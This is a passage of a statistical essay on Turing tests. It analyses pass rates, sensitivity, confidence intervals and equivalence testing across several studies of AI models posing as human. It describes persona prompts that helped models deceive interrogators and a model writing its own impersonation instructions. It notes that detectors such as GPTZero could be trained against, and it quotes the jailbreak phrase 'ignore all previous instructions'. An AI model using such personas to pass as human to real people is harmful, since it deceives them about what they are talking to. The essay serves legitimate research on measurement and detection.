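The theory assumes that each conversation leaves the interrogator with an impression of how human the witness seems. These impressions vary between conversations for both machines and people, but people seem more human on average. The interrogator answers "human" when the impression passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average impressions for people and machines, measured in standard deviations. Response bias is the position of the threshold, which is lower for a trusting interrogator than for a suspicious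 one.

Three hypothetical groups of interrogators meet the same machine. All three have a d′ of 1, so they are equally good at telling it from people.

| Interrogators | Call people human | Call the machine human |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 84% | 50% |
| Neutral | 69% | 31% |
| Suspicious | 50% | 16% |

The machine meets both the 30% and the 50% standard with trusting interrogators, only the 30% standard with neutral ones, and neither standard with suspicious ones. The machine and the interrogators' ability to detect it are the same in all three cases.

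To find d′ for a two-party test, one needs both rates:

d′ = z(rate at which humans are called human) − z(rate at which machines are called human)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of zero means interrogators can't tell machines from people, and a negative d′ means they call machines human more often than they call people human.

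For GPT-4 in the 2023 test, z(66%) is 0.41 and z(49.7%) is −0.01, so d′ is about 0.42. Judges therefore had a modest but real ability to tell GPT-4 from humans, which comparing the 49.7% with 50% would not have shown. The next table gives the same calculation for the other two-party tests, using their published rates. A machine counts as meeting the 50% baseline if its rate was not significantly below 50%.

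| Machine witness | Its pass rate | Human rate | d′ | Baselines met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA, 2023 | 22% | 66% | 1.18 | None |
| Bots in "Human or Not?" | 40% | 73% | 0.87 | 30% |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 49.7% | 66% | 0.42 | 30%, 50% |
| GPT-4, 2024 | 54% | 67% | 0.34 | 30%, 50% |
| GPT-4o, undergraduates | 77% | 71% | −0.19 | 30%, 50%, human rate |

These values are calculated as if all interrogators in a test shared one threshold. Since some are surely more trusting than others, a typical interrogator's true sensitivity is probably a little further from zero. A pass rate published on its own, such as PC Therapist's five judges out of ten, can't be converted into d′.

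In a three-party test the threshold drops out, because the interrogator compares two impressions and picks the stronger. Both impressions vary, and the difference between them varies more than either does alone, by a factor of √2. The formula is therefore:

d′ = √2 · z(accuracy)

Accuracy here is the share of games in which the interrogator picks the human. The formula also works in reverse, so it can be used to roughly convert results between the two formats. Interrogators with a d′ of 0.42 should pick the human in about 62% of three-party games, so GPT-4's 49.7% corresponds to a three-party pass rate of about 38%. GPT-4o's 77% corresponds to about 55%. These conversions assume that interrogators would judge the same way with a human alongside for comparison, which they may not.

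### More human than humans

GPT-4.5's 73% pass rate means that interrogators picked the human only 27% of the time. Since z(27%) is −0.61, d′ is about −0.87 (or −0.86 from the exact counts). The players of "Human or Not?" had a positive d′ of the same size, which means they could tell bots from people fairly well and usually labelled them correctly. The interrogators in the 2026 study separated GPT-4.5 from people about equally well but usually swapped the labels.

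Jones and Bergen write that a machine with a 50% pass rate in a three-party test is indistinguishable from a human. By that standard, GPT-4.5's pass rate of 73% is too high for it to count as indistinguishable. Interrogators chose it over the human witness nearly as consistently as they rejected ELIZA, which they did in 77% of its games. Something in GPT-4.5's messages set it apart from the human witnesses, even though interrogators took that difference as a sign of humanity.

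An interrogator could in principle exploit this by choosing the witness who seemed less human. That choice would have been right in 73% of the games with GPT-4.5 but only 23% of the games with ELIZA, so the strategy would help only an interrogator who knew which machine was playing.

An earlier study, *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), also found a preference for a machine over people. It gave transcripts of Turing test conversations to new human readers and to AI models, none of whom could ask questions of their own. Both groups judged GPT-4 to be human more often than they did the real people.

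Jones and Bergen's explanation is that interrogators can't measure how human a witness is. Interrogators can only compare the witness with their own idea of how people or AI systems behave, and a machine may fit their idea of people better than an actual person does. Jones and Bergen concede that a significant difference from real people, even in the model's favor, might suggest that the model has failed a test of indistinguishability. But they reply that people differ from one another too. If two real people competed as witnesses, one might regularly win because of personality or manner of expression, and nobody would conclude that the winner wasn't human. A successful machine need only seem more human than most people do, just as it might write better poetry than most people.

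"Human or Not?" provides some support for this reply. Players recognised their partners as human 86.7% of the time when the partners were rude or vulgar, but only 69.2% when they were very polite. Treating the two groups as two kinds of witness gives a d′ of about 0.6, which means a rude person would beat a polite one about two times in three in a three-party game. GPT-4.5's record against the students and Prolific workers is close to that, so a lead of that size can exist between humans.

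The reply shows only that GPT-4.5's behaviour could fall within the human range, since a witness unlike any real person might also win 73% of its games by matching what interrogators expect. To find out whether it does, researchers could have people compete against people, with each person playing many games, and check whether anyone wins as often as GPT-4.5 did. In the 2026 study, each participant was a witness in only four rounds, always against a machine.

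A machine can have a pass rate close to 50% and still be distinguishable from a human. LLaMa with the persona had an overall rate of 56%, but Prolific workers chose it as the human 65% of the time. Even a rate of exactly 50% could result if half the interrogators reliably identified the machine and the other half reliably mistook it for the human.

How much this matters depends on what the pass rate is meant to measure. A machine that misleads interrogators more often than a man posing as a woman does has done more than Turing asked. Arate of 73% is therefore a better result than 50% if the aim is to measure deception, but a worse one if the aim is to measure likeness to people.

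The human witnesses were also at a disadvantage because they had no persona prompt. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have matched the model if they too had been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. The 73% pass rate compares a model that had these instructions with people who didn't, and nobody has yet measured how well people would do with them.

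## How the number of games affects the verdict

GPT-4.5 without a persona won 32 of its 76 games with Prolific workers, a pass rate of 42.1%. Another 76 games would probably have given a different figure. A tester wants to know the long-run rate, which is the pass rate the machine would settle at over thousands of such games. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for that rate, calculated by a method whose ranges contain the long-run rate in about 95 studies out of 100. For 32 wins in 76 games, the interval runs from 32% to 53%.

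At the bottom of that range, interrogators pick out the machine about two times in three, and near the top they can't tell it from a person. Jones and Bergen still describe the machine's rate among Prolific workers as "indistinguishable from humans", because it was not significantly below 50%.

### A rule that favours small studies

To apply this rule, researchers calculate the p-value, which is how often a machine would score this low or lower if interrogators were only guessing. They usually call a rate significantly below 50% if the p-value is under 0.05. Jones and Bergen report a p-value of 0.09 for GPT-4.5 without a persona, so it passed.

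The p-value depends on the number of games (n) as well as on the pass rate. A simple version of the calculation is:

z = (pass rate − 0.5) × 2√n

A pass rate is significantly below 50% when z is lower than −1.645. With a pass rate of 42.1% over 76 games, z is about −1.4, so the machine does not fail. At the same pass rate over about 110 games, z would fall below −1.645 and the machine would fail.

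Almost any machine would pass if the study were small enough. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that won 23% of its five-minute games in the 2026 study, would probably win about two games out of nine. The p-value for two wins in nine is also 0.09, so a researcher who ran nine games and used this rule could report that ELIZA had passed the Turing test. Very large studies have the opposite problem. A machine that won 4,900 games out of 10,000 would fail, though no interrogator would notice a difference of one percentage point from 50%.

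It is a mistake to treat a failure to find a difference as proof that there is none. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), the AI researchers Hayes and Ford objected that the imitation game builds in this mistake, because the machine succeeds when the interrogator detects nothing. They pointed out that nobody can say how hard the interrogator should have looked, or what would have happened if the interrogator had looked harder. A pass rate with an interval does show roughly how far a machine falls short, so they went too far in also claiming that such an experiment can't measure partial success. But their point about looking harder stands, because playing more games narrows the interval without making the interrogators look any harder.

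Psychologists often make the same mistake. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, counted 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them based this conclusion on a nonsignificant result. Lakens explains that such a result may only mean that the study lacked statistical power, the chance of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists. For example, if GPT-4.5's long-run pass rate without the persona were 40%, a test of 76 games would have only about an even chance of showing that the rate was below 50%.

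Jones and Bergen acknowledge the problem of confirming a null result. Their stricter standard avoids this problem by requiring a rate significantly *above* 50%, which is harder to show with a small sample. GPT-4.5 with the persona met that standard with a rate of 73%, so its pass doesn't depend on a null result.

### ChatGPT 5.2 in Finland

A Finnish study shows how little a pass can mean when there are few games. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 to do worse in Finnish than earlier models had done in English, because Finnish makes up little of the text that models are trained on and its everyday spoken form differs markedly from the formal written one. In earlier research, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns. Segersven and Henttonen therefore predicted in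 their preregistration that interrogators would do better than chance. The model would pass if the interrogators did not do significantly better than chance.

The researchers recruited participants through a Tampere University database in May 2026. Sixty-six people registered and 36 completed the experiment. Each played two games at once, as interrogator in one and human witness in the other. After each question, the interrogator saw both witnesses' answers together, picked the one they thought was human, rated their confidence from 1 to 4 and gave a reason. After at least three questions, they gave a final verdict on the whole exchange. Games had no time limit and took between 30 and 100 minutes, but interrogators asked only about five questions on average, so the games contained little more conversation than the five-minute games in California.

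The model wrote its own persona prompt. The researchers told it about the experiment and asked for instructions that would make a language model a credible imitator. It proposed a Finnish student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who should try to seem ordinary rather than intelligent or helpful. The persona was meant to use incomplete sentences, small hesitations and the occasional inconsistency, and to avoid lists, balanced arguments and constant friendly agreement.

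When asked, ChatGPT 5.2 listed many of the behaviours that seem human, which bears on Jones and Bergen's suggestion that models can't easily infer them. Segersven and Henttonen also added an instruction to make each answer about as long as the human witness's. They concede that this may have made the imitation easier, though it also stopped interrogators from spotting the model by length alone.

Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. (The researchers counted a verdict as undecided if the interrogator gave it the lowest confidence rating.) They summarised the verdicts with an identification ratio:

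identification ratio = (right − wrong) / (right + wrong + undecided)

The ratio is 1 if every verdict is right, −1 if every verdict is wrong, and around 0 if interrogators guess. In Finland it was 1/36, or about 0.03, which was not significantly different from zero, so the model passed.

With a standard deviation of 0.97 across the 36 interrogators, the 95% interval for the ratio is:

0.03 ± 2.03 × 0.97/√36, or about −0.30 to 0.36

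If undecided verdicts count as half right, a ratio of 0.36 means interrogators are right 68% of the time, and a ratio of −0.30 means they are right 35% of the time. The study is therefore equally compatible with interrogators who identify the model in two games out of three and with a model that beats real Finns in almost as many.

Suppose Finnish interrogators can pick out the human 70% of the time, and all of them give definite verdicts. With 36 games, the study's test would detect this ability in about 74% of such studies, and the model would pass in the rest. If interrogators were right 60% of the time, the test would detect their ability only about 26% of the time. Detecting 60% accuracy 80% of the time would take nearly 200 games.

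The interrogators' reasons are more informative than the final score. Half the participants began by judging the language of the answers, but this approach did worst across the 178 question-by-question verdicts, with an identification ratio of −0.35. The ratio was 0.14 for verdicts based on memories, tastes or feelings, and 0.29 for those based on the known habits and limits of language models. Colloquial Finnish misled people most. Sixteen participants cited it in 23 verdicts, always as a sign of a human, and they were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided 6 times. In one game, the interrogator asked what advice each witness would give their ten-year-old self. The human suggested starting to exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18, but the interrogator chose ChatGPT, whose answer left out a comma and used a colloquial verb form.

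Getting only two of 17 definite verdicts right is very unlikely to be luck, since the chance of doing so badly by guessing is about 1 in 850. So the interrogators had noticed a real difference between the witnesses and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Their overall score looks like guessing partly because misleading cues cancelled out useful ones. If Finns learn that models can write colloquially, the same model may do worse in a repeat of the study. Segersven and Henttonen treat knowledge of AI as one of the things that determine the result.

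### Non-inferiority and equivalence

Drug regulators have long had to judge claims that two treatments are about equally good. They require the researcher to state in advance the smallest difference that would matter, called the margin, and then to show that the real difference is smaller.

A new drug is *non-inferior* to an existing one if it is not worse by more than the margin, and *equivalent* if the difference in either direction is within the margin. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) states both rules in terms of the 95% confidence interval. The whole interval must lie above the lower limit for non-inferiority, and between the lower and upper limits for equivalence. A drug that is much better than the old one is therefore non-inferior but not equivalent, as the US FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical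 Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) points out.

In a three-party test, the interval for the machine's pass rate corresponds to the interval for the difference between drugs, and 50% corresponds to no difference. With a margin of ten points, a machine is non-inferior if its whole interval lies above 40%, and equivalent if the interval lies between 40% and 60%. Ten points is only an illustration, and a fairly generous one, because a machine at 40% loses to the human in 60% of its games, which puts the two witnesses' rates 20 points apart.

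LLaMa with the persona won 84 of its 151 fifteen-minute games (55.6%), with a 95% interval from 48% to 63%. The lower end is above 40%, so LLaMa is non-inferior to the human witnesses. The upper end is above 60%, so the study doesn't show that LLaMa is equivalent to them. Lakens uses two one-sided tests, a slightly more lenient method that amounts to checking a 90% interval. That interval runs from 49% to 62%, so the conclusions are the same.

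Lakens would call the LLaMa result undetermined, since the data show neither a difference from 50% nor equivalence to it. The rule that a machine passes unless it scores significantly below 50% counts every undetermined result as a pass.

The next table applies the ten-point margin to seven results, all of which count as passes under the researchers' rule. The intervals are calculated from the published counts.

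| Machine and players | Games won | 95% interval | Non-inferior? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona, both groups | 185 of 254 | 67–78% | Yes | No |
| GPT-5, persona, 15 minutes | 89 of 150 | 51–67% | Yes | Not shown |
| LLaMa, persona, 15 minutes | 84 of 151 | 48–63% | Yes | Not shown |
| LLaMa, persona, undergraduates | 49 of 108 | 36–55% | Not shown | Not shown |
| LLaMa, no persona, Prolific workers | 33 of 70 | 36–59% | Not shown | Not shown |
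| GPT-4.5, no persona, Prolific workers | 32 of 76 | 32–53% | Not shown | Not shown |
| ChatGPT 5.2, Finland | 16 of 36, 3 undecided | 32–65% | Not shown | Not shown |

Only three of the seven passes are evidence that the machine is not much worse than a person, and none shows that the two are about equally convincing. For GPT-4.5 with the persona, the data rule out equivalence because the machine did too well. The others had too few games to tell whether machine and human were equivalent.

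Showing equivalence takes many games. If a machine's long-run rate is exactly 50%, a study needs roughly 260 games for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within ten points, and over 1,000 for equivalence within five. Non-inferiority within ten points needs about 200. No result in the Finnish study could have shown equivalence within ten points, since even a split of 18 right and 18 wrong gives an interval from about 34% to 66%. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which applies both kinds of test to language models that replace human annotators, reports similar difficulties in simulations. When the models were equal to the humans, its equivalence test accepted them only 7% of the time with 100 items and 52% of the time with 300.

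A non-inferiority test suits a study of deception, and an equivalence test suits a study of likeness. The hard part of both is choosing the margin. The EMA wants the margin justified by what would matter to patients. If a trial of feasible size can't rule out a difference that matters, it says researchers should admit this rather than pick a margin they can achieve. Lakens is more permissive. He proposes that psychologists use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect reliably when neither theory nor practice suggests a margin.

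For Turing tests, the EMA's advice is safer than Lakens's fallback. With 36 games, the fallback gives a margin of about 24 points, so a machine with a long-run rate of 27%, which was ELIZA's rate among the Prolific workers in the five-minute games, would count as equivalent to a person. Because the margin grows as the study shrinks, small studies are again easier to pass, though readers can at least see the margin and object to it.

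### Repeated games and several machines

All these intervals are calculated on the assumption that the games are independent. They aren't when one interrogator plays the same machine many times, because a person who is fooled once is likely to be fooled again. Suppose ten people play ten games each, and the correlation between verdicts by the same person is 0.2. A standard formula divides the number of games by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2, or 2.8, so the hundred games provide only about as much information as 36 independent ones. A tester who ignores this will report an interval that is much too narrow.

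*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* found that interrogators in the 2023 public test were more accurate if they had played more games. Practice may have helped them, or better interrogators may have kept playing. Either way, the pass rate in such a test depends partly on how many experienced interrogators took part.

Each interrogator played at most one game against GPT-4.5 with the persona, which avoids most of this problem. Human witnesses had no such limit, so an unconvincing person could have lost to the model more than once. The true interval around 73% may therefore be slightly wider than 67% to 78%, but hardly wide enough to reach 50%.

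Testing several machines also makes it more likely that at least one will pass by luck. If four machines each have a long-run rate of 40% and each play 76 games, each has about an even chance of avoiding a significant result, so the chance that at least one passes is over 90%. Luck could also produce a result like the two passes without a persona in the 2026 study, which tested six machines.

Researchers who run many tests usually correct for this by requiring a smaller p-value before they call a difference significant. This is sensible when the claim is that a difference exists. In the fifteen-minute study, the correction weakened the evidence that GPT-5 had beaten the human witnesses. But when a machine passes by *not* differing significantly from 50%, the correction makes passing easier. With a correction for just two tests, GPT-4.5 without the persona, if it had stayed at 42.1%, would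 have failed at about 150 games instead of about 110. Under a non-inferiority test, the correction makes passing harder, as it should, because the machine needs a significant result to pass.

Preregistration keeps researchers from picking whichever machine, group or rule looks best after they see the results, but it doesn't make a weak rule stronger. A more useful preregistration would also fix the margin and the number of games needed to test it.

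### What a weak opponent can rule out

Extra games don't help if the interrogators are guessing, because with enough random verdicts a machine will pass an equivalence test too. Drug trials have the same weakness. The FDA warns that similar results for two drugs can mean "either that both drugs were effective or that neither was effective", and the EMA notes that a trial that is bad at detecting differences makes treatments look more alike than they are. The EMA therefore considers it ideal, where ethics allow, to include a third group who get a placebo. If the established drug doesn't beat the placebo, the trial can't be trusted to compare that drug with the new one.

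ELIZA serves as a control in a Turing test, like a placebo in a drug trial. Its low pass rates show that the interrogators weren't all guessing and that the software hadn't mixed up the witnesses.

ELIZA's win rate doesn't rule out that many interrogators were guessing. Among the Prolific workers in the five-minute games, ELIZA won 27% of the time. In the worst case, all those wins came from people who chose at random. Random choices favour ELIZA half the time, so about 55% of the verdicts would have been guesses. If the same share of verdicts in GPT-4.5's games without the persona were guesses, its pass rate among the interrogators who were trying would be about 33% rather than 42%. The real share of guesses was probably much smaller, because some interrogators gave reasons for choosing ELIZA, but ELIZA's win rate alone can't establish that.

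The same calculation helps LLaMa in the fifteen-minute study, where removing the largest possible share of guesses raises its 56% to about 58%.

Catching ELIZA also takes little skill. An interrogator who notices that a program turns statements into questions may still miss a language model's subtler faults. A tester could learn more about the interrogators' skill by adding a program that interrogators in earlier studies caught about 60% of the time and checking whether the new interrogators catch it as often.

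The Finnish study had no weak opponent, so its final score alone doesn't show whether the model was convincing or the interrogators were inattentive. The best evidence that they were paying attention is the 15 wrong verdicts based on colloquial language, because people choosing at random would have been right about as often as wrong.

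## How the interrogator's skill affects the verdict

A machine can pass a Turing test either because its messages are so like a person's that even a brilliant interrogator could not tell them apart, or because the interrogator overlooks or misreads the differences. The pass rate can be the same in both cases, but a better interrogator could change the verdict only in the second.

In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish two reasons an interrogator might fail to identify the machine. They call it a failure of encoding if the machine's texts don't differ from people's, and a failure of readout if the texts differ but the interrogator doesn't use the difference.

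### Differences that people miss

Zhao and colleagues used written answers to the Strange Stories test rather than conversations. In this test, people read a short story about, say, a lie or a misunderstanding and explain why a character acted that way. The researchers kept only correct answers, so that nobody could identify the AI by its mistakes, and paired each AI answer with a person's answer about the same story. They had 119 pairs with GPT-4 and 120 with the newer GPT-5. The interrogators were 3,824 people who each judged one pair. Half had to find the human's answer and half the AI's.

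The researchers scored every answer on twelve features, including length, typing errors, punctuation and repetition, to see how much an interrogator could have noticed. They fitted a logistic regression, a simple formula that weighs the differences between two answers and predicts which one the human wrote. It was 98% accurate with GPT-4's answers and 93% accurate with GPT-5's.

People did much worse, as their sensitivity (d′) shows. The table also includes the two models, which judged the same pairs.

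| Interrogator | AI answers by | d′, finding the AI | d′, finding the human | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 | 78% and 73% |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 66% and 56% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 | 65% and 27% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 | 92% and 90% |

The accuracies are estimates calculated from the published d′ values, allowing for the researchers' correction for the small number of judges per pair. The d′ values are about 1.4 times what the three-party formula, √2 · z(accuracy), would give, so they aren't directly comparable with the −0.87 for GPT-4.5.

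People who tried to identify the human in pairs of a human and GPT-5 were right only about 56% of the time. A machine that did this well would probably pass a Turing test with a few dozen games. Yet a formula using twelve features identified the human in 93% of the same pairs, so the interrogators mostly didn't use the evidence available to them.

GPT-5 also wrote more like a person than GPT-4 did. On the same kind of measure used for people, the formula's sensitivity fell by about a third between the two models. People's sensitivity fell by 43% when they were looking for the AI and by 75% when they were looking for the human, so GPT-5's more humanlike writing doesn't seem to explain the whole decline.

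Zhao and colleagues trace part of the rest to interrogators' outdated habit of treating longer answers as a sign of AI. This worked for GPT-4, whose answers were longer than people's. GPT-5's answers were not, but interrogators still judged by length. GPT-5 could instead be recognized by its denser punctuation and lack of typing errors, but most interrogators paid little attention to either. Those who used chatbots at least a few times a week no longer relied on length when looking for the AI, and they were better than others at finding it, though no better at finding the human.

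People did better when they looked for the AI answer than when they looked for the human one. This is odd because each pair contained one of each, so finding either identifies both. Turing tests normally ask for the human. If the same gap exists in conversations, a tester could lower a machine's pass rate by several points just by asking which witness is the machine.

As an interrogator, GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer whether it was looking for the AI or the human, so it did fairly well at finding the AI and far worse than chance at finding the human. GPT-5 was right about nine times in ten in both tasks, close to the highest score the researchers' correction allows (a d′ of about 2.6). It relied on punctuation, repetition and typing errors, much as the formula did. Its explanations were less reliable than its choices. For example, it called detail a sign of AI but tended to pick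 the more detailed answer as the human's. People's explanations matched their choices better, though far from perfectly.

These figures don't apply directly to a Turing test. The formula was trained on answers labelled with their source, whereas the people had no examples and made one judgement each. Interrogators couldn't ask questions. Nobody had told GPT-4 or GPT-5 to write like a person, which matters a great deal because a prompt can remove the features that gave GPT-5 away. The persona prompt behind the 73% included instructions never to end a sentence with a full stop, to leave out apostrophes and to keep most replies under five words.

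### The conversations behind the 73%

In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) looked for remaining differences between human and AI witnesses in the transcripts of Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. They selected 557 games with long enough conversations and asked AI judges to identify the human witness from both conversations in each game. The table compares two chatbots with the people who played the games.

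| Judge | Persona witnesses | All other machines | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human interrogators | 40% | 69% | 55% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 93% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59% | 96% | 78% |

The chatbots easily caught language models that had no persona. When the models used a persona, the chatbots did only a little better than guessing, and people did worse than guessing.

GPTZero, a commercial AI detector that works from the probability a language model assigns to the wording, picked the right witness in 89% of all games. Hager and colleagues report that its accuracy held steady whether or not the machine had a persona. It did worst against ELIZA, which it identified only 59% of the time, while both chatbots identified ELIZA every time. They describe GPTZero as more a detector of language models than of AI. Without ELIZA's games, GPTZero was right about 93% of the time (calculated from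 the paper's counts).

So the persona had removed or reversed the differences between the models' messages and people's that people look for, but left others in place. Vocabulary alone doesn't explain the remaining differences, since a classifier that counted words scored 47%, while a neural network trained on labelled transcripts scored 78%. The passes with the persona therefore seem to have happened mostly because interrogators missed differences that were still there.

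GPTZero had the advantage of working from finished transcripts, while the interrogators had to hold two conversations at once under a time limit. Hager and colleagues point out that the best judges were released after the models they were judging, so they may have been trained on similar writing. A developer could presumably train a model to defeat GPTZero.

GPT-4.5 still passed, because Turing's game tests whether an average human interrogator, not software, can tell a machine from a person. But this evidence confirms that GPT-4.5's messages could be told apart from a person's, as the lopsided 73% already suggested. Published transcripts let other people check which kind of pass a machine has achieved, but few of the older tests allow this.

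### What interrogators ask and notice

Jones and Bergen sorted their interrogators' questions by strategy, and one game could count towards more than one. Interrogators made small talk, such as asking about the witness's day or job, in 61% of games. They asked about feelings, opinions, humour or experiences in 50%, and asked directly whether the witness was human in 19%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, although Turing's own sample questions were about a sonnet, a sum and a chess position.

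When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned style (27%), such as a typing error, and the way the conversation went (23%), such as a witness who kept avoiding questions. Others wrote that they could just tell. Style and the way the conversation goes are the things a persona prompt controls most directly.

Interrogators were right most often when they wrote something strange, such as nonsense words or random letters, or tried a jailbreak (a message like "ignore all previous instructions", meant to make a model abandon its prompt). They did worst when they asked about the weather or human experiences. Jones and Bergen suggest that models are trained on so much text about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face that they can easily write about such experiences.

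The data don't establish that typing nonsense helps interrogators reach the right verdict. Few interrogators tried the unusual strategies, and those who did may have been better at the game anyway. An interrogator might also try a jailbreak because they already think the witness is a machine, in which case the jailbreak wouldn't be the reason for the right verdict. A researcher would have to assign strategies at random to find out whether they work, and nobody did that here.

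Undergraduates asked more logic and maths questions than Prolific workers and identified more of the machines. But they were more accurate than the workers with every strategy except one, so their choice of questions explains little of the difference in accuracy.

The same caution applies to interrogators' reasons. They were right unusually often when they picked a witness as the human for *not* knowing something, in one case because the witness "didn't know something that any AI should know". That is a sensible way to catch a model that shows off its knowledge, but the persona prompt told the model that it had no expansive knowledge of the world and shouldn't pretend to. The accuracy figures pool all six machines, so a cue that exposes GPT-4o without a persona might make GPT-4.5 with one seem more human. In Finland, interrogators who took colloquial language as a sign of a human were usually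 wrong.

Judges might be expected to do better when they can ask questions than when they only read a transcript. A study in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026 included a small test of this. Antipov (2026), in *Человечество провалило тест Тьюринга. Причём машины оказались умнее судей*, reports that people who read finished conversations judged 64% of those between two humans and 57% of those between two AI systems to be human, a difference that was not significant. The researchers then let people question a human and GPT-3.5 Turbo through a phone app, and nobody was fooled in ten conversations.

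The contrast is less dramatic than it looks because the model's stock refusals to certain questions helped the interrogators identify it. Its typing speed and the length of its messages were also clues. When the researchers replaced it with Llama 3 70B and switched off the safety restrictions, interrogators began to make mistakes. So choosing one's own questions probably helps against a model that hasn't been prepared for them, but the advantage may shrink once someone fixes its most obvious habits.

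### Practised and informed interrogators

Knowing a lot about AI made no consistent difference to interrogators' accuracy in Jones and Bergen's games. Neither what people said they knew about language models nor how often they used chatbots predicted accuracy in both five-minute groups, and the fifteen-minute study found no effect either. In the five-minute games, accuracy varied with the number of games an interrogator had completed among the Prolific workers, but not among the undergraduates.

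Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) got a very different result with longer texts. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, they asked people to label 300 non-fiction articles as human-written or AI-generated. The majority vote of five frequent users of AI writing tools was wrong about only one article.

The studies differ in ways that could explain this. An article gives the reader hundreds of words to examine, while a witness in a five-minute game may write only four short replies. A vote among five people also removes many individual errors. Someone who drafts text with a model every day learns its default style, which is less useful for recognizing a model that is playing a shy teenager. Zhao and colleagues' result falls in between. Their test used single answers of a few sentences and no persona, and frequent chatbot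 users had an advantage in one of the two tasks.

The 2026 study couldn't have identified any interrogators who can reliably detect GPT-4.5 with its persona, because each person faced it at most once. Interrogators picked the human over it in 69 games, but one game per person isn't enough to distinguish skill from luck. Jones and Bergen propose recruiting experts in AI or psychology, paying people for correct verdicts and letting them practise with feedback. Any of these changes could lower the pass rate of the same model.

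Knowing the witness is another kind of skill. In the Personal Imitation Game (November 2026), the interrogators had known the real person for two to thirteen years. They still picked him over the program in only 13 of 20 rounds, which doesn't settle whether knowing him helped.

The rules kept the interrogators from using much of what they knew as friends. Wellyanto and colleagues gave the players a topic to discuss, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and disqualified anyone who tried to settle the matter with a personal question. The interrogators also believed that the impostor was another friend, not a machine. When the researchers asked afterwards whether any player might have been an AI, only 6 of the 20 said they had suspected it.

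The friends mostly noticed exaggeration. The program used too many emojis and repeated the same phrases in the same format. One friend said it used the author's favourite cheer too early in the conversation, when he usually saves it for the end. Another called the other player incompetent and found it suspicious when he didn't push back. A stranger could have noticed the repetition but not the misplaced cheer. Private knowledge also helped, as when the real author mentioned New Orleans, where he and the interrogator had been to a bachelor party.

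Closeness can also help the impostor. Before testing the program, Wellyanto and colleagues ran 30 rounds in which one friend imitated another, and interrogators were right in 17. They were wrong every time in the closest group but right every time in the next two closest. Each group had only three rounds, so this may be chance, but close friends know more about what to look for and what to copy.

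Wellyanto and colleagues cite another project, the Individual Turing Test, which found that programs imitating a particular person fail when that person's acquaintances judge them and do much better when strangers do. In an ordinary Turing test, the witness doesn't have to imitate a particular person, so the interrogator has less to check.

### AI interrogators

Two reports in October 2026 seem to disagree about whether machines make good interrogators. Simple programs beat people on most tasks in the *Nature Human Behaviour* study, but seven chatbots tested in a study from Paris Cité University almost never recognised another AI.

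The *Nature Human Behaviour* study covered 72,191 judgements of answers from 636 people and 37 AI models. According to Harvard's *Can You Spot the Bot?*, it went beyond conversation because people now also meet AI through photographs and other images. The six tasks included naming the objects in a picture, captioning it and moving one's eyes across it. According to Antipov, human judges recognised 63% of the machines' lists of objects, while programs acting as judges recognised 72% of them and 90% of the human lists. Judges saw eye movements as a series of dots; people recognised 50% of the machine-made paths, and the programs recognised 80%.

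These programs were classifiers trained for each task. They learned from examples which patterns went with which source, so they didn't need to understand a conversation or guess how a person might behave. For the same reason, they can't replace a general interrogator. A classifier trained on eye movements, for example, can't judge a conversation.

The seven chatbots in the Paris study had no such training. Müller (2026), in *KI scheitert am umgekehrten Turing-Test*, names one model from each of seven developers, including OpenAI's ChatGPT 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Each chatbot could ask a single witness up to ten questions, then had to give a verdict, a probability and its reasons. The witnesses were 20 members of the research group and the same seven models.

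Müller writes that the chatbots caught three machines in 238 tests, while Agarwal (2026), in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, gives three in 98. Given the study's design, both numbers could be right. Seven chatbots each questioned 20 people, which makes 140 tests, and each questioned seven models under two sets of instructions, which makes another 98, for a total of 238. Only those 98 tests had a machine to catch, so the pass rate was 95 out of 98, or 97%.

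Leniency explains part of this, since the chatbots rated real people as 78% likely to be human on average. But it can't explain why they rated the machines higher, at 88%. Like the people who chose GPT-4.5 over a fellow student, the chatbots seem to have detected a real difference but drawn the wrong conclusion about which one was human.

The chatbot interrogators' questions may have contributed to their low detection rate. They asked most often about emotions (14%) and memories (13%), and mostly justified their verdicts by how authentic the personality seemed or how believable the feelings were. Human interrogators also did badly with questions about human experience. In the three cases where a chatbot caught a machine, the main clue was that its answers were unusually structured and uniform. All three appear to have involved models with minimal instructions, since Müller gives a detection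 rate of 6.1% for those and zero for models told to have a consistent personality, vary their short answers and make small mistakes.

Chatbots have also done badly as interrogators in other tests. *Human or Machine?* (2026) had nine AI models judge spoken dialogues. They averaged 45% accuracy, against 73% for people, and the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%. Several called most dialogues human, while another leaned toward calling them machine. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and a number of AI agents talked in groups and then tried to identify the humans. The AI agents did consistently worse than the people. The agents' messages were on average more than three times as long as the people's, which gave the people an easy clue.

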